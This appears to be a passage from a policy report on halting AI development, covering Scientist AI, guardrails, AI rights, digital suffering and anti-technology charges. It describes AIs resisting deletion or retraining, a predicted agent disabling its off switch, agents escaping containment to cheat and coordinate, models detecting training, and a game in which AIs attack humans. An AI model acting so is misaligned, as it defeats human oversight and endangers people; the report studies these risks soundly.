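Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but does only that, a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road, and a chatbot may answer questions on many subjects but does nothing else. Aguirre would let people build tools like these, under rules that become stricter as a system combines more of the three qualities. He wants governments to stop developers from building systems that are strong in all three, mainly by capping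 computing power. Anyone who built one would also be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless.

Other researchers divide agency more finely. Fourie writes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and argue that different combinations call for different oversight. Such schemes let a regulator restrict some agents without banning them all, but someone has to decide how much of each quality is too much.

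### A system that predicts and does not act

Both proposals assume that a system that only answers questions is fairly safe. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, thinks today's chatbots don't meet that description. Developers train them to imitate the writing of humans, who have goals, and then reward the answers people like, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI.

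They think an AI is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one state of the world to another. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers deliberately counted one label twice as heavily as another.

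Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that might explain the data. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It uses every plausible theory, weighted by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right is how well the theory predicts the data. The second is the theory's prior probability, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1,024 times less weight. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would get less weight than an honest one, because the agenda takes extra bits to write down and doesn't improve the fit to the data. They add that the threat of hidden agendas needs more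 research.

The probabilities should be calibrated, so that events the system rates at 10 percent happen about 10 percent of the time. Averaging over theories also keeps the system from relying on only one explanation when the data support several.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out three rules for training the predictor:

1. **Separate claims from facts.** If a repairer's email says that a refrigerator works, the training data record that the repairer wrote this on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
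2. **Explain the claims.** The system must treat "the refrigerator works" as an unknown that may help to explain why the repairer said so and why the customer disagreed. Users can then ask whether it works, and not just what a repairer would say.
3. **Never reward consequences.** Training adjusts the system only by how well it explains a fixed set of data. Nobody scores a prediction by what happens after people read it. Later events may enter the data for a new training run, but only as more evidence to explain.

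The third rule addresses an old worry about machines that only answer questions. If developers rewarded a forecaster for being right over many years, it could improve its score by making the world more predictable. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. They would also restart the system for each question so that it carries no plan from one to the next.

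### How strong the safety argument is

The 2026 paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly set up predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

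The proof is short, and its conclusion depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 predictors makes all 10,000 errors.

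They say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny because the errors are treated as independent. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as large as the share of predictors with that blind spot. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Nobody can compute either number directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove it.

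MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, would raise a deeper objection. It considers solving hard problems over long periods almost the same as pursuing goals, so a predictor good enough to answer the hardest questions might contain a goal-seeking process that nobody put there. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict what an agent will do without being one, and that a hidden agent would have to produce consistent errors, which training penalises. They concede that the network could contain information that never appears in its stated explanations. The training rules remove two known sources of unintended goals, which is an advantage over current methods, but removing them doesn't prove there are no others.

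### Checking what agents do

Scientist AI could also make existing agents safer by acting as a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. In the design the 2025 paper describes, the system works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

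Suppose the office assistant proposes to delete 4,000 old messages. The guardrail gives a weight of 0.9 to the theory that they are duplicates, in which case the chance of serious harm is 1 percent. It gives 0.1 to the theory that some are the only record of open complaints, in which case the chance is 80 percent:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089

With a limit of 5 percent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that had adopted the more likely theory would have reported 1 percent and allowed the deletion.

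Small risks can still add up. If the assistant takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of serious harm, every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 86 percent. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem and leaves it to designers to set a limit for the whole series. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency.

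Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the frontier, and a policy that relied on it, unlike a halt, would need someone to continue building more capable AI.

### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers, including the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview of it, but no released model.

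The third paper reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. While a model processed a sentence, the researchers either blanked out part of its internal activity or added random noise to that activity. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. This gives LawZero another reason to want a system with no goals to hide, but the experiments did not test Scientist AI.

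The 2026 safety paper states what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but it does not give a finished method and leaves testing to future work. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. They expected weaker assurances from it because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

### Why companies prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents are more useful than tools because they save people the work of acting on every answer. A customer with a broken refrigerator, for example, wants somebody to replace it and has little use for an estimate of the probability that a replacement would satisfy her. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make. If he is right,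 companies that build only tools will lose to companies that build agents.

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. In their 2025 paper, they say that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI. But they think science needs agents less than people suppose. Scientist AI could propose the experiment that would best distinguish between rival theories, human researchers could run it, and the result would become new data. The system would choose experiments based on what people would learn from them, so it could seek information without seeking any particular outcome.

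For other work, the 2026 paper suggests putting the agency into ordinary program code, where people can read and audit the goals. This code could search databases or use other tools, and would consult the predictor about the risks. That is a promising answer to hidden goals, but a government that adopted it would be regulating how agents are built rather than banning them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as part of LawZero's current research.

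Commercial pressure is also a weak argument against a law. It explains why companies won't give up agents voluntarily, but if a law binds all of them, none will fall behind the others by complying. Competition between countries is harder to eliminate. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that governments will find it easier to agree if they can get most of the benefits of AI without agents.

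### From a predictor to an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent. A user asks what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. A short program can repeat this loop thousands of times. The 2025 paper acknowledges the problem and notes that a user could create such an agent by accident.

The new agent's goal would come from its user, so it might have no goals of its own in the sense used here, but it could still be dangerous. Suppose someone asks the predictor what an agent would do to close as many complaints as possible. If such an agent would disable its off switch, an accurate predictor will give that answer and the program will carry it out, even if the predictor has no wish to survive.

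Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers and refuse those that carry too much risk. This protects a service that its developer runs, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the screening. They acknowledge that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and treaties.

A ban on agents would therefore have to control what people do with AI as well as what developers build. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, but a few lines of code are enough to turn a predictor into an agent, and an inspector who watches only training will miss that step. This objection applies less to Aguirre's plan because his caps on computing power would cover the most powerful systems whether or not they were agents. But the caps make his plan closer to a ban on superintelligence. Under a ban on agents alone, developers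 could keep making predictors more capable, and the agent that someone might build from a stolen predictor would become more dangerous each year.

### Withdrawing agents already in use

When Drexler wrote in 2019, there were hardly any autonomous agents to ban. As of December 2026, agents are ordinary products, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Companies that have reorganised their work around agents would lose money under a ban, and their customers would lose services they rely on.

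A ban would mean giving up more now than in 2019, but wide use has also made the dangers easier to see and strengthened the evidence for a ban. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

The wording of a ban would determine how many products it removes. A coding agent that writes and runs a program does something that Mitchell and her colleagues reserve for their highest level of autonomy. A law covering every such agent would remove some of the most useful AI products, but one that exempted agents working within limits set by people could leave most of those products available and mainly restrict later ones. Aguirre's threshold also allows many current agents. But companies improve their agents gradually, and no single update turns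 a permitted agent into a forbidden one, so regulators would have to choose a cutoff on a continuous scale and defend it.

Governments have phased out widely used products before, including leaded petrol and refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Substitutes that did much the same job made this easier. Scientist AI might one day replace agents in research, but nobody has yet built a full version, and it would not by itself answer customers or repair software. In the meantime, a government could forbid agents to take the most dangerous actions and require an independent check on other consequential ones. Developers could start by using existing models for those checks, though these models may also have unintended goals.

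## If AI agents have interests that count morally

If some AI agents have interests that count morally, whether to halt development also depends on what people owe them. Philosophers call anything that matters for its own sake a moral patient. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) contrasts moral patients with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because of the person who uses it.

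People who think AI may become a moral patient draw opposite conclusions about a halt. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks the prospect weakens the case for delay. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks it calls for a ban on some kinds of AI research.

### Whether losing humanity means losing everything

Barnett addressed his argument to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and many of whom want to delay AI. He says they usually argue that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while delaying progress by a few years would lose comparatively little. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. Delaying AI is therefore justified because it gives researchers time to reduce the risk, even if people alive today must wait longer for better medicine.

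Barnett objects that this reasoning applies to an asteroid strike but not to an AI takeover. A large enough asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that replaced humans might build one, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. Impartial utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, so they can't treat human extinction by AI as the loss of nearly everything of value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species. He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But every generation dies and another replaces it, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial point of view.

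If the distant future no longer settles the matter, the interests of people alive today weigh more, and Barnett thinks these favour speed. He supposes that AI has a 2 percent chance of wiping out humanity and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die of other causes in each of those years:

Deaths avoided, on average: 1 percent of 8.2 billion = 82 million

Deaths during the pause: 10 × 68 million = 680 million

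The comparison assumes that, without a pause, AI would have saved all 680 million people. If it would have saved only one in ten, the pause would lead to 68 million deaths and be slightly better than not pausing. The result also depends on how much a pause reduces the risk. One critic accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to cut the risk by clearly more than one percentage point a year, which would justify it even without counting future generations. Barnett himself says that delay is rational for anyone who thinks extinction is likely, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

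### Replies to Barnett

Several critics replied that they had never claimed to be impartial between humans and every other possible being. One said he valued the survival of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that people can judge the future only by values they hold. Children share their parents' genes and culture, so they inherit many of their values, but nothing comparable ensures that an AI will. He added that the present generation has obligations to later ones and no right to trade away their influence.

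Barnett answered that human data and training will shape the AIs that people actually build. He also suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to show how partial they sound. He doubted that most people care as much about the species as his critics do, and described a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone gets 100 more years in a utopia, after which humanity dies out painlessly and sentient aliens take its place. In the second, everyone lives through two brutal years and dies painfully, after which a new set of humans carries on. Barnett expected most people to choose the first.

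That choice shows only that survival of the species isn't all people care about, and they may still care about it a great deal. Partiality isn't a mistake, either. Barnett is openly partial to his own family and friends, and accepts that others may hold different moral views. But his argument does show that people who defend delay on purely impartial grounds need a further argument about what AI lives would be worth.

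Critics challenged Barnett on this point. One called it a very strong claim that an AI civilisation would have comparable value, and said he had given no evidence for it. Barnett replied that AI lives might be worth more than human ones or less, and that people should suspend judgement. But the two futures can still differ in expected value when we are uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that AI lives are worth as much as human lives and an even chance that they are worth nothing. An AI future would then be worth half as much as a human one in expectation. Losing half the value of a vast future would still be an enormous loss, so the usual case for delay would be almost as strong. Barnett's argument works only if the expected values are nearly equal, which requires a real chance that AI lives are worth more than human ones.

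Barnett argues that AI lives will count morally. He thinks that preferences matter morally, and he expects commercial pressure to produce AIs that have them. He points out that people who fear an AI takeover expect the same thing, since they predict agents that pursue their own aims. If AI had no preferences, both their fear and his argument would lose force. A critic answered that a system can behave as though it has preferences without having any that matter, and asked whether a thermostat has preferences, or a plant that grows towards the light. Premise 1, that advanced AI will have its own goals, therefore supports Barnett's argument only if having goals is enough to make something a moral patient.

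Another participant suggested that a pause would at least give time to make AIs more cooperative. Barnett doubted that people would use the time well, because making AI serve human interests might entrench existing habits and institutions. He would rather give AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society.

### Trade instead of war

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose such rights, but their aim is to protect people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Their argument does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. It concerns AIs that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead, and have goals that partly conflict with those of their makers.

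Under present law, such an AI is its maker's property. The company would want to delete or retrain it, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more, and the AI would want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other for good, or leave the other alone. The numbers are invented, and the AIs' payoff comes first:

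| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AIs changes little, because they already expect people to switch them off.

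A law against deleting AIs could keep the peace, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose that under this law, AIs that obey get 1,500 when humans exploit them, and humans get 3,500. The AIs then do better to obey than to fight for 1,000, and humans still do better to exploit them than to leave them alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also get more by exploiting AIs without the protection, so the AIs would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

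Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goal. Courts can enforce thousands of small bargains like this, even though they could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack, and trade can continue.

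The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, which is true only if the impatience is very slight. If each side values every trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, all the trades it could ever make are worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 in total. A surprise attack is then worth more than trading, however long trade might last. An AI that expected people to cancel its rights within a few years would have good reason to be that impatient.

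Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even to an AI that does everything better. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goal. But if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let people starve.

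Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits. Even with contracts, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack, so they recommend granting rights early to show that people intend to cooperate. AIs might also use their earnings to become too powerful to need human partners. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would take rights away from AIs that broke rules against acquiring weapons or political influence, or against improving themselves without oversight. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, one that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, would have no reason to trade.

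The proposal therefore doesn't refute the case for a halt. Salib and Goldstein say that forbidding such AIs until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", and offer rights as a plan for a world that builds them anyway. But their game weakens the step from premise 2 to disaster. People with conflicting goals usually trade instead of fighting, and AIs of roughly human ability might do the same.

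### A moratorium on artificial suffering

Both Barnett and the critics of delay who want to share the world with AI assume that creating such beings is acceptable. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) argues that it may be a terrible wrong. Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber people, and he fears what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, a vast increase in experiences that a being would avoid if it could. He says evolution has already caused one such explosion by producing animals that suffer. Nobody can calculate the risk of another because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he considers it unethical to take a risk this large without being able to calculate it. During the ban, researchers would study what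 suffering is, and their findings could end the ban early, extend it or narrow it.

By Metzinger's account, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own.
3. Some of those states feel bad, in the sense that it wants them to end.
4. It experiences the model as simply real, and so can't distance itself from the bad state.

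Agency guarantees none of these. The office assistant could keep trying different ways to close a request and feel nothing when they failed. Metzinger thinks that perfectly rational artificial agents might have their preferences frustrated without suffering, and that a machine of low intelligence might suffer intensely. His ban would therefore forbid a robot of low intelligence that could feel pain, but allow even a dangerous superintelligence if it felt nothing.

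*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also treats consciousness as insufficient for suffering, but adds that a conscious AI that could not suffer might still be able to flourish, and so deserve moral consideration. That possibility explains much of the disagreement between Barnett and Metzinger. Suppose that nine of every ten AIs have lives worth +1 and the tenth has a life worth −5. The total is +4, so someone who weighs good and bad equally has a reason to create them. Giving suffering three times the weight changes the total to 9 − 15 = −6, which is a reason not to create them. Metzinger explicitly puts preventing suffering ahead of increasing happiness.

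Experts disagree about whether computer systems capable of subjective experience would have good or bad lives overall. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and participants leaned slightly towards good. The median estimates were a 20 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Participants were also divided on a moratorium on creating them until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Some wanted time to prepare, while others feared that a delay would cause the first digital minds to arrive when more was at stake. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider the subject important.

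### What the moratorium would stop

How much Metzinger's ban covers depends on how "knowingly risks" is read. Caviola and Saad report that Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its models. A company that investigates whether its models have welfare would seem to run the risk knowingly, while one that never investigated could claim not to have known. Read broadly, the ban would amount to a halt, because it would stop most frontier development.

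*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports a narrower rule against building conscious AI on purpose, which could begin with limits on funding. It considers a race to break the rule unlikely, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. Metzinger is less confident, since companies might find suffering profitable if it made machines learn faster. The rule also wouldn't cover conscious AI created by accident. Butlin and Lappas think the organisations training the largest models are the most likely to create one, even if they aren't trying to. They propose that these organisations publicly commit to principles for their research and for what they tell the public. A broad ban could also stop research into how to avoid creating consciousness, though Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

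*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument for a ban unsound as formulated and based on a category error. But it describes him as predicting human-like suffering on a global scale, whereas he says that there may be no conscious machines for centuries and that their suffering could be quite unlike ours. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a stronger reason for doubt: as Butlin and Lappas explain, he thinks that only living things can be conscious. If he is right, the ban would prevent no suffering. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) sides with Metzinger and adds that general intelligence may tend to create conditions hostile to whoever has it. If so, the ability that made conscious AIs useful might also make them prone to suffer. This is more speculative than Metzinger's argument, which requires only that nobody can yet rule out artificial suffering.

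Even a full halt would not completely protect AI agents, because if any existing system could suffer, companies could still run as many copies of it as they liked. Many milder policies rely on monitoring AI agents closely and shutting them down when they misbehave, and participants in Caviola and Saad's survey named both practices among the safety measures that could harm digital minds. Some also thought that better alignment would help both people and AIs, since an AI that wanted what people wanted would need less coercion.

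## Whether wanting a halt means opposing technology

Anyone who calls for a halt to AI development, whether to protect people from AI or to spare AI from suffering, can expect to be called a Luddite. The charge matters because people who reject new technology as such would want to stop AI even if it never had goals of its own. If supporters of a halt oppose technology in this way, their belief that AI will have its own goals isn't their real reason for wanting one.

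### Luddites and neo-Luddites

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning writes in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) that they attacked the gig mills and shearing frames owners had brought into their workplaces, because these machines threatened their jobs and the communities they loved. According to Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*, they had no national organisation and left no lasting movement or official creed. They objected to particular machines and to the terms on which people would have to work, though their name later came to mean an irrational fear of machines.

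According to *The Neo-Luddites*, Glendinning revived the name "Luddite" to give legitimacy to people who were troubled by recent technology and resisted it. She writes in her manifesto that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology", but she also calls for dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and genetic engineering technologies, television, and computers. She favours solar, wind and water power, organic farming, and tools that their users can understand.

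Some of Glendinning's complaints are about specific harms, such as the poisoning of workers in electronics plants. But she argues that regulating or eliminating individual technologies like pesticides isn't enough, because the destruction comes from a worldview that treats technological development as the key to social progress. Making a plant safe would answer the complaint about poisoned workers but not the one about the worldview, which is why the manifesto comes close to blanket opposition despite her denial.

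Blanket opposition to technology is hard to find even among neo-Luddites. The Los Angeles Times' *Stop the World* (1992) quotes a very broad complaint from Jerry Mander, a leading figure in the movement, who urged people to look hard at everything technology had promised over a century, from peace to joy. But Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, admits that he loves films, calls electricity a marvellous convenience and admires the word processor he is writing on, though he fears that dependence on computers will end in disaster. He thinks a neo-Luddite can make such compromises.

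Glendinning also said that she wasn't against technology, so the same denial from someone who wants to halt AI proves little. It is more useful to know which technologies they accept and why they treat AI differently.

### Giving up only the most dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that humanity give up the most dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules and atoms. He wrote that he was clearly "not a Luddite" and that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life.

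Joy singled out these three fields because their products might copy themselves, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, but he expected small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He therefore wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and recognised how much this would offend scientists like himself.

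Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce, because companies were developing these technologies for profit and nobody could clearly separate the military uses from the commercial ones.

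In *Promise and Peril*, Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply, calls worldwide relinquishment obviously unrealistic. These are objections to premise 5, that a halt can work, and their strength doesn't depend on how Joy felt about technology.

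Joy was also disturbed by a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that they can no longer switch them off, and then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski a Luddite and his actions criminally insane, but insisted that this did not refute his argument. By the same reasoning, even if every supporter of a halt hated technology, that would not make AI any safer.

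### Why Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI differently

In *Are you anti-technology?*, a short answer to readers of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they publicly champion nuclear energy and the enhancement of human intelligence. They also support cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine). If a reckless invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, Yudkowsky and Soares would let those customers decide whether to use it.

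Yudkowsky and Soares even applaud some technologies that hurt people who never agreed to the danger. They think the world was better off once industrialisation was complete, although London burned a great deal of coal to industrialise and many people got lung cancer as a result. Because they expect some of these views to be unpopular with their readers, listing them is better evidence that they don't oppose technology than a bare denial would be.

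They write that AI differs from other technologies in how many people it puts at risk. Gambling with your own life is different from gambling with the lives of customers or bystanders, and gambling with the whole human species is different again. They consider this gamble especially bad because the field is immature and the odds are awful.

The odds matter as much as the scope. Many activities, including some research on viruses, carry a tiny chance of killing everyone, and few people would stop all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is high for AI because they expect it to have goals of its own that conflict with ours, and the ability to act on them. Someone who rejects those premises could agree with everything they write about coal and challenge trials and still see no reason to halt AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a specific objection to AI, and they would lose their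 main reason for treating it differently from coal if it had no goals of its own.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. In *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, he argues for faster work on technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include monitoring wastewater for new viruses, vaccines that anyone with ordinary medical equipment could make, and better computer security. He wants developers to build AI as a tool rather than as a highly autonomous agent.

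Buterin distrusts attempts to slow technology in general. He thinks technology has done so much good that the harm from any delay is hard to overstate. He also thinks that whoever cheats on a slowdown will get ahead. But critics impressed him by pointing out that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, long before anyone finished building these defences.

His first response to them is liability, mainly for people who use AI, but also for companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He would even consider holding equipment owners liable if an AI broke into their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, because this would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability rules weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

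One way to do this is to put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, though not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed their approval every week. Since one set of signatures would cover every machine, nobody could approve some machines and not others, and governments would find it hard to exempt their armies. Buterin regards this as a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what requires a supercomputer now.

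In this report's terms, Buterin supports a conditional pause. He also writes that "the only way out is forward" and sees no contradiction between the two.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the conflict as a personal crisis. A scientist, he worked mainly on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book about neural networks, but later began to doubt whether he should have. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book offline, but decided these steps would be short-sighted until he had thought the problem through.

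Nielsen's worry extends well beyond AI. He fears that science will eventually discover what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple instructions that an ordinary person could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Science has already made nuclear explosions possible, which would have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics. He expects superintelligence to hasten such discoveries. If superintelligence weren't approaching, he would probably leave the problem to later generations.

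A person can fear where science leads without opposing science. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) says he is uneasy about arguments for slowing technology down, but he denies that more technology always means progress. People made progress when they restricted asbestos and the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, even though both supported profitable industries.

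Nielsen admires Buterin's plan but has three doubts about it. Attack and defence are hard to tell apart, and many countries describe even their nuclear weapons as defensive. Markets pay too little for protection; the makers of Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Some recipes for ruin might also have no defence at all, in which case people would be safe only as long as nobody discovered them. Although Nielsen has devoted his life to science, this last doubt brings him close to Joy's proposal to limit certain kinds of knowledge.

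### Limits that opponents of a halt accept

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 that is nearly the opposite of Glendinning's. Fortune (2023) reported that it lists risk management, sustainability and technology ethics among its "enemies". The magazine's columnist, who also longs for technological abundance, objected that these ideas need not prevent progress and can help guide it.

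Most of the people cited here who oppose a halt would accept limits that are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Kaplan wants experts to approve powerful systems. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects a ban because AI is "roughly a normal science", dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. That comparison allows strict rules, since biologists handle the deadliest viruses only in sealed laboratories.

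### When stopping AI means stopping growth

People who want to pause AI often say that they favour technology and economic growth in every other case. Matthew Barnett expects this to become less credible as AI accounts for more of the growth. He points to simple economic models in which AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then produce most new inventions and most improvements in people's lives, so stopping it would be much like stopping technology itself. He compares this to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies.

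The effect of a halt on economic growth depends on how much of that growth comes from AI. If AI contributed half a percentage point of growth a year in one hypothetical economy and 17 points in another, a halt would remove AI's contribution in both.

| | AI is one industry among many | AI drives most growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth without a halt | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| Growth that a halt removes | 0.5 points | 17 points |
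| Share of growth lost | 0.5 ÷ 3, or one sixth | 17 ÷ 20, or 85 percent |
| Size of the economy after a ten-year halt, compared with no halt | 95 percent | 22 percent |

Barnett is right that "just one exception" would be misleading in the second case. Anyone who asks for a halt in that economy should say that they are asking people to go ten years without most of what technology would have brought them.

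But we can't tell from the numbers why anyone wants a halt. The same person could propose it in both economies for the same reason, and only the resulting loss would differ. That loss counts against premise 5, that the loss from a halt is smaller than the risk. To decide whether someone opposes technology as such, we need to know what kind of harm they fear. One of Barnett's critics similarly replied that people should accept slower growth if it notably lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. In 1880 nobody had a comparable reason to fear electricity. If they had, a pause might have been sensible even though so many later inventions depended on electricity.

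The growth and the danger also have the same source, because an AI that could replace people throughout the economy is the kind that might be able to act despite us, as premise 3 requires. If Barnett is right, a halt would therefore give up the most growth when its supporters think the risk is greatest.

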